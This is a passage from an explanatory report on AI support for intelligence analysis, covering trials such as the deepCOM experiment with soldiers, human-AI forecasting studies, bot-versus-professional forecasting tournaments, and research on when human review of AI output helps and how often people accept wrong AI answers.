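
| Subject of the questions | With AI | Keyword search | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where and when the attack took place, and who held the area | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.002 |
| Evidence for and against a release of gas | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.365 |
| Casualties and damage | 3.6 | 2.1 | below 0.001 |
| Whom each government blamed | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.061 |
| How each side said the gas was released | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.219 |
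| The US air strike that followed | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.053 |
| Reactions to the air strike | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.378 |
| **All questions** | **18.2** | **11.5** | **0.007** |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the AI made no difference. For the total it is less than one in a hundred, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because the groups were small and scores varied widely within them. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads suggests a true gap of between about 2 and 12 points.

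Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the AI helped mainly with questions that have a short factual answer, and that the benefit shrank as the material became more complex and ambiguous. The evidence is good for the first claim but weaker for the second. The AI group scored 71 per cent more than the other group on the more complex question of how each side said the gas was released, a larger proportional lead than on the place and time of the attack. Scores on the release question varied so much that the lead could be due to chance, but this does not show that the AI was no help. Several of the complex questions also came late in the exercise, when both groups were running out of time.

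In the second part, the AI group's probabilities were closer to the experts', with an average distance of 0.85 compared with 1.04 for the other group (p = 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). The clear gains were in judging which gas the attackers had used and why the United States had struck back. The groups did not differ significantly in judging whether the Western or the Russian account of the attack was true, which is probably the judgement a commander would care about most.

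The two groups also reported similar confidence. This is mildly reassuring, since an assistant that made people more confident without making them more accurate would be dangerous. But the soldiers were asked how confident they were given the quality of the information available, and both groups had the same 50 articles, which may explain the similar answers. The experts were more confident than either group, possibly because they had time to read everything.

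### What counted as a right answer

Experts wrote the answer key, which hardly matters for a question such as the date of the attack, because the answer is in the articles. It matters more for the probabilities. Some of the propositions were predictions, for example that Russia would attack US allies in the region in response to the air strike. By the time of the experiment, events had shown whether some of these were right, but the researchers still scored the answers against the experts' opinions. A soldier who disagreed with the experts and was right would have lost marks. The result therefore shows that AI brought novices closer to the views of senior colleagues, but those views can be wrong, as they were about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

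It is also unclear how much an experienced analyst would gain. Nitzl and colleagues assume that such analysts would value the tools even more than the students did. It is also plausible that they would value them less, because people who already know a subject have less need to search quickly for basic facts. The evidence that AI saves time is weak too. It compares the soldiers' 30 minutes with the experts' 3 hours and 49 minutes, but the researchers imposed the half-hour limit on soldiers with and without AI, and the AI group averaged full marks on only two of the 21 questions.

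The experiment did not measure overreliance. The researchers planted no false output in deepCOM, but they included two trick questions. The first was which other nations took part in the US air strike, and the answer was none. The second was what pointed to a conventional explosion without any release of gas, and the expected answer was "nothing". The AI search got both wrong because it always finds some passage that could fit the question. The researchers do not report how many soldiers copied its answers. Going by the order of the questions, the AI group still did better than the other group on both.

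This weakness matters in intelligence, where the right answer is often that there is no evidence. An analyst who used such a search in 2002 to look for signs that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme would have received a passage whether or not it proved anything. Showing the source helps only if the analyst reads it and notices when it does not support the answer.

One of the study's authors worked for Aleph Alpha, the German AI start-up that built deepCOM, according to the preprint (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2024). The published article declares no conflict of interest. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but a trial by people with no connection to the product would be more convincing.

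The soldiers had all three functions at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. In a survey afterwards, they rated the summaries 4.2 out of 5 for military analysis, the search 3.4 and the labels 3.1. Three soldiers had planned to use the labels but gave up because of errors such as people marked as places. The software writes summaries mostly by deleting parts of sentences. When the developers let the model rephrase the text freely, it added things from its training that were not in the article.

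### Other tests of analysts' tools

Two evaluations from 2023 relied more on expert opinion than on scores. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti et al., 2023) used an expert evaluation to examine how software could support analysts without hiding its reasoning or encouraging misplaced trust. *SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee et al., 2023) presented a system that writes the first draft of a situation report, which tells officials how a crisis is developing.

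SmartBook groups news articles into major events within two-week periods. It generates strategic questions about each event, such as whether Russia was positioning forces for further action in Ukraine, and answers them in short summaries with links to the sources. Before finishing the design, the researchers interviewed ten analysts with government or military experience. Nine saw AI as a way to improve their own work. Six were content to check its drafts as they would a junior colleague's, while the other four wanted substantial control over choices such as which sources to use.

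Evaluators judged that more than 80 per cent of SmartBook's questions asked for strategic information and that more than 90 per cent of its summaries were tactically useful. An expert analyst who edited the drafts removed less than 2.5 per cent of the text and spent most of the effort adding evidence. These results are promising for a drafting tool, but they do not show that analysts who start from its drafts reach better judgements. An editor may leave a sentence alone because it is right, or because it reads well and the editor does not think to check it. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know which sentences were false and compare the edited reports with reports written without SmartBook.

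In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) expect AI to combine satellite images, phone-location records, social media and documents into one system that can answer strategic questions. They ran an uplift study, which tests how much AI adds to what people can do without it. They call the study preliminary, so it is a better reason to run larger trials than to accept any particular estimate of accuracy.

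Trials are scarce partly because some work is easier to score than other work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of 37 core papers, found that researchers had concentrated on collection and analysis, where a computer can readily score the results. They had neglected verification and human review, which the paper describes as among the tasks most critical to reliable intelligence.

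No 2026 trial with serving analysts has come to light, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since an agency might well keep its results secret. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment that compared West Point cadets with members of the public on a hypothetical target-identification task, with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets are future officers rather than serving analysts, and identifying a target is a narrower job than weighing conflicting reports about a government's plans.

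### Scoring a forecast

Geopolitical forecasting is a useful substitute because it resembles part of an analyst's job and has a true score. Researchers usually use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of 80 per cent, there are two possible scores:

- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
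- The event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower is better. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25, which makes a handy benchmark for knowing nothing.

The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 80 per cent can expect an average score of 0.16 (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64). One who exaggerates to 95 per cent can expect a worse score, about 0.18, because the rare misses add so much to it. As with calibration, only the average over many forecasts is meaningful.

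Forecasting leaves out much of what makes intelligence analysis hard. The questions have a clear outcome by a set date. Forecasters in these trials work from public information and rarely have to ask whether an adversary planted it.

### From statistical models to chatbots

The US intelligence agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition for systems that combined human and machine forecasts. One entry, SAGE, combined people's judgements with the output of statistical models, including a type that predicts future numbers in a series from past ones. SAGE was more accurate than its human-only baseline, according to *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024).

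They also describe an earlier system called Human Forest, in which people chose their own set of comparable past events and looked up how often the outcome had occurred. Those forecasters beat a statistical model. Neither system used a language model, so forecasters could not ask the system questions or dispute its answers.

Schoenegger and colleagues tested that kind of conversation in November 2023. They recruited people online and kept 991 who had used the chatbot and passed the checks. Each participant predicted six numbers for the end of December, including how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean, the dollar's price in roubles and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Because the forecasts were quantities, not probabilities, the researchers measured how far each one was from the true value and adjusted for the different scales.

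The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots. The first was GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, one of the small group of people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It had to start from the base rate, meaning how often similar events had happened, and then adjust for the case at hand. The second chatbot was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The third was an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

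People with the good adviser made errors 24 per cent smaller than those of people with the weak model, and people with the bad adviser made errors 28 per cent smaller. The difference between the two advisers could easily be chance. This is strange because, when the researchers asked the advisers directly, the bad one put the number of sea arrivals at nearly six times the true figure, while the good one was about 20 per cent too high.

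The result is less strange when the questions are considered separately. On sea arrivals, people with the good adviser had about half the error of the control group, and people with the bad one hardly improved. On Bitcoin, the good adviser's own forecast was about half the true value, and its users did slightly worse than the control group. Removing the Bitcoin question, one of only six, was enough to change which adviser looked better. Without it, the good adviser cut errors by 41 per cent and the bad one by 29 per cent. The researchers ran that comparison after seeing the data, so it is less secure than the main result.

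The bad adviser may have helped by giving people a starting point. Few members of the public know even roughly how much computing power the Bitcoin network has, and without help some guesses were wildly wrong. Even a poor estimate can keep someone from making a much worse one. An analyst who has followed Mediterranean migration for years already knows the usual monthly figures and would have less to gain. The trial did not test this explanation, and it found no consistent evidence that weaker forecasters benefited more.

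The control group also had a chatbot, so the trial compares a strong model that gives forecasts with a weak one that does not, rather than AI with no AI. The strong model is also three years old and had no internet access. An analyst with a current model could expect better advice, though their own judgement might not improve as much.

### How people used the model

Later evidence is thin. In its passage on people forecasting with AI, the August 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a preliminary pilot and a preregistered study that matches the one by Schoenegger and colleagues. It notes that the preregistered study does not establish why the assistance worked.

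The pilot is more recent and its results are much less uniform. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) recruited 78 students and other adults in Berkeley, California. They discussed questions in teams of three, then each entered their own forecast. The 30 questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events, and covered economics, international relations and business. Some teams had one of four language models and others had none.

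After watching how people with a model had worked, Ming sorted them into three groups. "Automators" took the model's answer with little thought of their own, "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it, questioning and adding to its reasoning. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so that answering 50 per cent to everything scores 25:

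| Forecaster | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone | – | 5.5 |
| The market's own probabilities | – | 3.5 |

All 42 people who had a model averaged about 13.6, barely better than the 14.7 of people without one, so access to AI alone did little on that measure. The large differences appear only between the styles, and they are much harder to interpret because Ming did not assign anyone a style. The Cyborgs were also more curious, more intellectually humble and better at taking another person's perspective, so they may have been better forecasters regardless of how they used the model.

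The Validators' score is the most troubling for intelligence, because the CIA plans to have analysts use AI to test their conclusions. The Validators would have scored better by answering 50 per cent every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to support their first guess when they should have challenged that guess. This also raises a doubt about having analysts record a provisional judgement before they see the machine's, although the purpose of that step is to keep a record of their own view, and they can still look for reasons to abandon it.

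Nine people are too few to settle the matter, especially since teammates had discussed the questions together. Ming left out one participant who had a negative score, which squared errors cannot produce. The paper describes the Cyborgs as matching or beating the market, but their average was slightly worse than the market's. Ming plans to control when people enter their forecasts relative to the market price, which matters because a later forecast can draw on newer information.

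In a side experiment, 30 other people used a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Of these, 30 per cent were Cyborgs, compared with 21 per cent in the main study, but people who would otherwise have copied an answer did no better than people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction at only 1 to 2 out of 10. Ming is preparing a larger, preregistered study that will assign the styles where possible. Until its results are available, the three groups are best treated as a hypothesis.

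### When analysts share an assistant

Combining several analysts' forecasts by averaging them usually improves accuracy, because one person's mistake offsets another's. Averaging may help less if the analysts all start from the same AI model's output, because they may make the same mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but made the group less accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect and found no consistent sign of it.

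The risk is still serious for intelligence, where analysts can mistake repetition for confirmation, as they did with Curveball's reports. According to the *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* survey, a weaker forecaster who makes different mistakes can add more to a group than a stronger one who repeats what the group already has.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep judgements independent in yes-or-no decisions. A person and a machine decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person chooses between them. The researchers applied this rule to six existing sets of decisions, which covered skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasting. Two of the six were on forecasting, including one from IARPA's competition. The rule was up to 10 percentage points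 more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions.

Suppose one person and a machine judge each case, and a second person decides when they disagree. Each person is right 70 per cent of the time, the machine is right 75 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The first person and the machine are both right in 52.5 per cent of cases. They disagree in 40 per cent, and the second person decides 70 per cent of those correctly, or 28 per cent of all cases. The final answer is therefore right in 80.5 per cent of cases, compared with about 78 per cent for a majority vote of three people and 75 per cent for the machine alone.

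The advantage disappears if people and machine make nearly the same mistakes, as they might if the first analyst had already seen the machine's answer. It also depends on the two being about equally accurate. If the machine were right 90 per cent of the time, the procedure would be right only about 87 per cent of the time, so including people would make the results worse than the machine's answers alone. Berger and colleagues tested the rule on decisions people had already made, so the test does not show how analysts would behave if they knew a machine was answering the same question.

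## When does an analyst with AI beat the AI alone?

An analyst who reviews an AI's answers makes them more accurate only by correcting more errors than they introduce. This gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI have on average done worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether intelligence agencies should expect the same depends partly on how well AI already does an analyst's work without help.

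### How well AI writes analysis

John Borek, who teaches intelligence analysis at the University of New Hampshire, and Seth Marcotte, a recent graduate of the programme, scored output from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on ODNI's rating scale for analytic tradecraft. They compared the results with those of human analysts, who have to meet the same standards. According to the university's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgements. They scored highest on considering alternatives, relevance to the reader and clear argument.

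The weak points are the first three of the nine standards in ICD 203. A reviewer can easily miss them because a draft that reads well and discusses two or three alternatives looks finished, so there is little reason to ask where each statement came from.

The university's summary names the two products but gives no model versions or scores, so the size of the gaps is unclear. Google and Microsoft regularly replace the models behind both products, and no one appears to have repeated the test on newer ones. Van Gelder (2019) pointed out in *The ODNI Rating Scale* that outsiders do not know how consistently reviewers apply the scale to real intelligence products, and that there is no independent measure of quality to check it against.

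Other work has found gaps in AI models' narrower skills. *Testing Time*, from NSPDI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, reports a test of 13 models on data that change over time. Many struggled with the order of events, which an analyst tracking monthly shipments to a weapons plant would need to get right.

### How well AI forecasts

Newer models' progress is easier to see in forecasting, where predictions can be scored against what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI bots answer the same questions as ten professional forecasters chosen for their track records. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 comparison, in which both sides answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss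 it with one another. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. They selected the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combined those bots' forecasts, usually by taking the median.

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the probability the bots gave to what happened and *h* is the probability the humans gave to it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the humans did better. To give a sense of scale, the last column shows what the bots would have said, at that score, about an event that happened and to which the humans had given 70 per cent:

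| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' forecast if the humans said 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the humans' remaining lead in the summer round is so small compared with the variation between questions that it could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. In the spring round, the human team did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but Metaculus notes that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

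A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had measured the pace of improvement. A model released in October 2024 had a Brier score of 0.117, and one the institute ran a year later had a score of 0.102. Based on that trend, the institute had expected parity in about November 2026.

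Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*, arguing that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone. That is a fair criticism of ForecastBench, and the institute warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The criticism does not apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where the professionals worked together on current questions and led by only 0.26 points in summer 2026.

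The company's other objection, that some AI systems may do well by copying prediction market prices, is more serious for intelligence. One older model's forecasts followed those prices almost exactly when the institute showed them to it, with a correlation of 0.994. Few of the questions intelligence agencies care about have a public market price, so a system that relied on prices would lose one of its best sources.

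Forecasters have largely accepted that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew that view in August in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), when a bot was leading a Metaculus contest open to both bots and people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts specialised AI forecasters level with or ahead of the best people on ordinary questions, and general-purpose models about six months behind. An agency should therefore not assume that its AI office assistant forecasts as well as a winning bot.

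AI has yet to show the same skill on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. In tests about a year before Alexander wrote, AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters, though they would not say how it compared with an average clever person. Policymakers often ask conditional questions, such as whether a government would back down if its banks lost access to dollars.

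### Adding a person to the AI

A tournament between people and bots does not show what happens when they work together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, statistically combined the results of 420 papers (a meta-analysis). Each paper had to report a peer-reviewed experiment comparing the results of people who did a task with generative AI with those of people who worked without it.

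AI agents did most of the reviewing. They collected 15,495 records by following citations from an initial set of papers, and rejected most of them after reading the abstracts. They read the remaining 2,403 in full where they could find a copy, and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from the 420 that qualified. An effect size here is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, which puts different tasks on one scale. The system repeats the search on a schedule, so the estimates will change as new experiments appear.

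The same three researchers had published a conventional meta-analysis in 2024, with 370 effect sizes and mostly older, non-generative AI. The two analyses share almost no studies but reach the same pattern:

| Comparison | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against a person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. The second row shows complementarity, which means that person and machine together do better than either alone. A negative figure means that, on average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, so a user who knew which one that was would have got better results by using only that one.

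The first estimate rests on much more evidence than the second. Only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone. Excluding the most unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. The method also slightly overstates the better performer's ability, because whichever side scores higher in a close comparison has probably had some luck. An agency that had to choose between a person and the AI in advance would sometimes choose the worse performer.

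Results varied widely between experiments, and the averages mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, so neither figure predicts how analysts would perform. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked their agents' work on only small samples of papers. But any errors they missed would have to be large and all in one direction to turn a clear shortfall into a gain.

In the experiments that also tested AI on its own, people gained most from AI when it was better than they were. This helps explain why both rows of the table can be true, since a weak performer who mostly adopts a strong AI's answers will improve a great deal but still score lower than the AI alone. The trial with German soldiers compared two groups of people, so it cannot show whether the soldiers improved on the software's own performance.

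### How many errors must a reviewer catch?

Simple arithmetic shows when a person improves on the AI. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, and an analyst sees its answer before deciding. Let *a* be the probability that the final answer is right when the AI was right, and *b* the probability that it is right when the AI was wrong. Then:

team accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*

The AI alone is right with probability *p*, so the team does better only if *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* is greater than *p*. Subtracting *p*·*a* from both sides gives the condition:

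(1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·(1 − *a*)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the analyst corrects a wrong AI answer, and the right side is the share in which the analyst changes a right answer to a wrong one. Underreliance lowers *a* and overreliance lowers *b*.

Now suppose the analyst is careful and keeps 95 per cent of the AI's right answers, so that *a* = 0.95. Over 1,000 judgements, the analyst would have to do the following to break even:

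| AI's accuracy | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers from the AI | Share of errors to rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 400 | 7.5% |
| 80% | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| 90% | 45 | 100 | 45% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 95% |
| 97% | 48.5 | 30 | impossible |

The reviewer behaves the same way in every row. When the AI is 80 per cent accurate, an analyst who catches one in four of its errors improves the results. At 95 per cent, an analyst who catches nine in ten makes them slightly worse. Above about 95.2 per cent, even a reviewer who caught every error would make the results worse, because they would spoil more right answers than the AI had errors to fix.

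The same formula explains why the confirmation tree in the previous section stopped working when the machine improved. Two people who were each right 70 per cent of the time preserved 91 per cent of the machine's right answers and rescued 49 per cent of its wrong ones. That was enough to help when the machine was right 75 per cent of the time, because they needed to rescue only 27 per cent of its wrong answers. When the machine was right 90 per cent of the time, they needed to rescue 81 per cent.

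A more suspicious reviewer catches more of the AI's errors but also overturns more of its right answers, so greater suspicion is not an easy remedy. As the AI improves, there are more right answers to overturn. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time and the reviewer corrects half its errors, review lowers overall accuracy when the reviewer overturns more than one in 38 right answers. At 99 per cent, the limit is one in 198.

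An analyst can also notice a wrong answer without being able to correct it. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves the right one, but an analyst who rejects a wrong account of why a general was dismissed still has to find the true reason among several. On such questions, *b* may be much lower than the rate at which the analyst notices errors.

The formula simplifies real analysis by treating every answer as right or wrong. An analyst who moves an AI's forecast from 80 to 75 per cent risks much less than one who reverses it. But the analyst's changes must still improve forecasts more often, or by more, than they damage them.

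Human review can therefore make answers less accurate. To know whether it helps, agencies would need to estimate *p*, *a* and *b* for each kind of work, using past questions whose answers are now known. They would need to do this again whenever the model changes, because a review process that raised accuracy with the old model may lower it with the new one. Where the AI is very accurate, it makes more sense for analysts to concentrate on answers they have a specific reason to doubt than to reconsider every one.

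### What analysts know that the AI does not

Analysts often have information the AI lacks, so the case for keeping them involved is stronger than these averages suggest. The forecasting tournaments used questions anybody could research. But an analyst may have secret reports the AI cannot search, or may know from a colleague that an informant has begun to repeat newspaper stories.

The value of such knowledge depends on the AI's record. An AI that is right 95 per cent of the time is right 19 times for every time it is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, an analyst should overrule it only on evidence that is more than 19 times as likely to turn up when the AI is wrong as when it is right. In the invented figures given earlier for the aluminium tubes, the match with Iraq's rocket was 18 times as likely if the tubes were for rockets as if they were for centrifuges. If an AI with that record had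 answered "centrifuges", the match alone would not quite justify overruling it.

But a record of 95 per cent is an average across a whole class of questions. An assistant without the Energy Department's files would have been much less reliable on the tubes, and an analyst who knew the files were missing could reasonably give its record little weight. This is a strong reason to tell analysts what an AI has searched. It is a weaker reason to keep human review permanently, because agencies are working to make more of their data available to AI.

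Some context may never be in the files. In *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, Dover considers a model that imitates how Finns think. It would take many models for different ages, regions and levels of education, checked against information collected in the real world, and he doubts that even these would capture enough nuance. He would use such a model to work through hypotheses, but not to replace other sources. An analyst who has lived in Finland may do better, although familiarity with a country doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it.

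### When one error costs more than another

The condition counts all errors equally, but a missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose an AI examines 1,000 situations, of which 20 are real preparations for an attack. If it misses 10 of them and raises 40 false alarms, it is 95 per cent accurate. Reviewers then catch five of the missed attacks but add 60 false alarms, and accuracy falls to 89.5 per cent.

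If a missed attack is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the AI's errors do 540 units of harm and the team's do 350. The reviewers therefore reduce the total harm even though they lower accuracy.

The agency could also catch more attacks without a human reviewer by setting the AI to raise an alarm at a lower probability. Given the harms assumed above for missed attacks and false alarms, an AI with well-calibrated probabilities should raise an alarm whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 2 per cent. Reviewers are worth adding if they find attacks that the adjusted AI would still miss, for example because they have a report the AI was not given. Officials also have to decide how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, which is a policy choice that no forecasting score can settle.

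### Accountability without a second opinion

ICD 505 makes intelligence personnel accountable for work that draws on AI. Government Executive (2026) reports that the CIA plans to keep people involved when it introduces its AI coworkers. A citizen harmed by a bad decision can reasonably expect a person to be responsible for it. These are good reasons to put a named analyst on every assessment, whatever the effect on accuracy.

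That analyst can be accountable without forming a second opinion on every point and overruling the AI whenever they disagree. A manager who signs off a specialist's calculation is responsible for choosing a competent specialist and asking sensible questions. Analysts could similarly be responsible for deciding which questions to give the AI, checking its sources and knowing its track record.

An accountable analyst would still have to explain the judgement. Borek and Marcotte found that the models did badly at describing sources and uncertainty, which are what the analyst most needs to explain. Until newer models do better, an analyst who signs an AI's assessment may only be accepting an answer they cannot defend.

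### Dividing the work

Analysts and AI may do better by taking different parts of a task than by having one check the other. Suppose a judgement is right only if somebody first assesses a source correctly and then weighs the evidence correctly. The person is right 90 per cent of the time on the first step and 75 per cent on the second, the AI is right 70 and 90 per cent of the time, and success on one step does not affect the other:

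| Who does the work | Source | Evidence | Whole judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 90% | 75% | 67.5% |
| AI alone | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| Person assesses the source, AI weighs the evidence | 90% | 90% | 81% |

When a task has two steps, and the analyst is better at one and the AI at the other, the two together do better than either alone, and neither has to catch the other's mistakes. The advantage disappears if one of them is better at both steps.

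Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better, relative to both people alone and the better single performer, in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is tentative because those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways, and the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests. They call for controlled experiments on who should do what.

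Borek and Marcotte's scores suggest that intelligence agencies could start by having the AI propose alternative explanations and draft the argument, while the analyst judges the sources, states the uncertainty and marks which statements are facts. The CIA plans a different division, in which AI coworkers will help draft key judgements and also check drafts against the tradecraft standards, including the three on which Gemini and Copilot struggled. That may still work, because an AI can sometimes notice a missing source description even if it would have left it out of its own draft. The agency could test this by giving the AI old drafts with known faults and counting how many of the faults it catches.

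## How often do people accept wrong AI output, and why?

Human review improves an AI's answers only if reviewers catch enough of its errors. No published experiment appears to have measured how many errors working intelligence analysts catch. Researchers have run such tests with tutors, military cadets and members of the public, who accepted wrong AI output at rates from about 8 per cent to more than 80 per cent. The rates vary partly because the tasks differed and partly because the researchers counted different things.

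### Measuring overreliance

The simplest measure is how often people are wrong when the AI is wrong. It can mislead, because some of those people would have been wrong anyway. Suppose an agency takes two old questions whose answers are now known and gives them to 100 analysts with an assistant that gets both wrong. Another 100 analysts answer the same questions unaided:

| | Hard question | Easy question |
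|---|---|---|
| Wrong without the assistant | 55 | 10 |
| Wrong with the assistant | 60 | 40 |
| Extra errors with the assistant | 5 | 30 |

Most analysts would have answered the easy question correctly without help, and the assistant did six times as much damage there as on the hard question. If the agency looked only at the second row, it would worry most about the hard question.

Researchers can also ask people for an answer before and after they see the AI's. If 90 analysts begin with the right answer to the easy question and 30 of them switch, the AI has misled one in three. On the hard question, 5 of 45 switch, or one in nine. This measure misses analysts who were already wrong and stopped looking because the AI agreed with them. It also doesn't work when analysts see the AI's draft first, because there is no earlier answer to compare. People sometimes change their minds on a second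 look, so the comparison group must also get a chance to answer twice.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the AI's figure divided by the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An analyst who starts at 30 per cent, sees an AI forecast of 80 per cent and settles on 60 per cent has moved 30 of the 50 points towards the AI, a weight of 0.6. The weight measures how much the AI influenced the analyst. Whether that was too much depends on how good the AI's forecasts are.

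*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that these measures suit language models poorly. The measures suit a single piece of advice that a person accepts or rejects, whereas a conversation with a chatbot can run to many turns, and a user may keep the chatbot's outline, reject one claim and borrow a phrase. The paper suggests comparing the AI's text with the user's final version sentence by sentence, recording whether users open the sources, and planting errors to see which ones users leave in. For an intelligence assessment, the natural unit to measure would be the single claim, because an analyst who deletes a false conclusion but keeps the false statement that "multiple reports confirm" it has still relied too much on the draft.

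### Tutors and lay people

In one education experiment that included a baseline without AI help, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025, *AI Knows Best?*) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise connects a specific achievement to the student's effort, so "good job" does not qualify. Everyone took a short training module first.

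The participants judged 20 responses unaided and 20 with each of four AI displays, the simplest of which showed only GPT-4's verdict. The researchers arranged for four of every 20 verdicts to be wrong. With verdicts alone, the error rates on the items the AI got wrong were:

| | Unaided | With AI verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 52% | 66% | 14 points |
| Lay people | 54% | 76% | 22 points |

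The tutors overrelied on the AI less than the lay people did, but still gave its wrong answer two times out of three. Even without seeing the AI's answer, they gave the same wrong answer about half the time. The AI made its errors on items that people also found hard, which is likely to happen in other work too.

These tutors, whose average age was 22, counted as experts because of their occupation, but without AI they scored 70 per cent overall, about the same as the lay people's 71 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that people with professional training defer somewhat less to an AI, but it cannot show how an analyst who was much better than a novice at the task would behave.

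### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a far larger test on a military task, surveying 9,000 adults, a thousand each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants compared an aircraft's features with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's.

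After five practice rounds with feedback, each person played ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, received advice from a supposed teammate and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

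Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to overrate it, and people who knew a lot to recognise its limits. They scored each participant's background in AI from quiz questions, how much the person had heard about AI, and experience with programming and AI applications. After adjustment for age, education and other differences, the chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background. It peaked at 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence.

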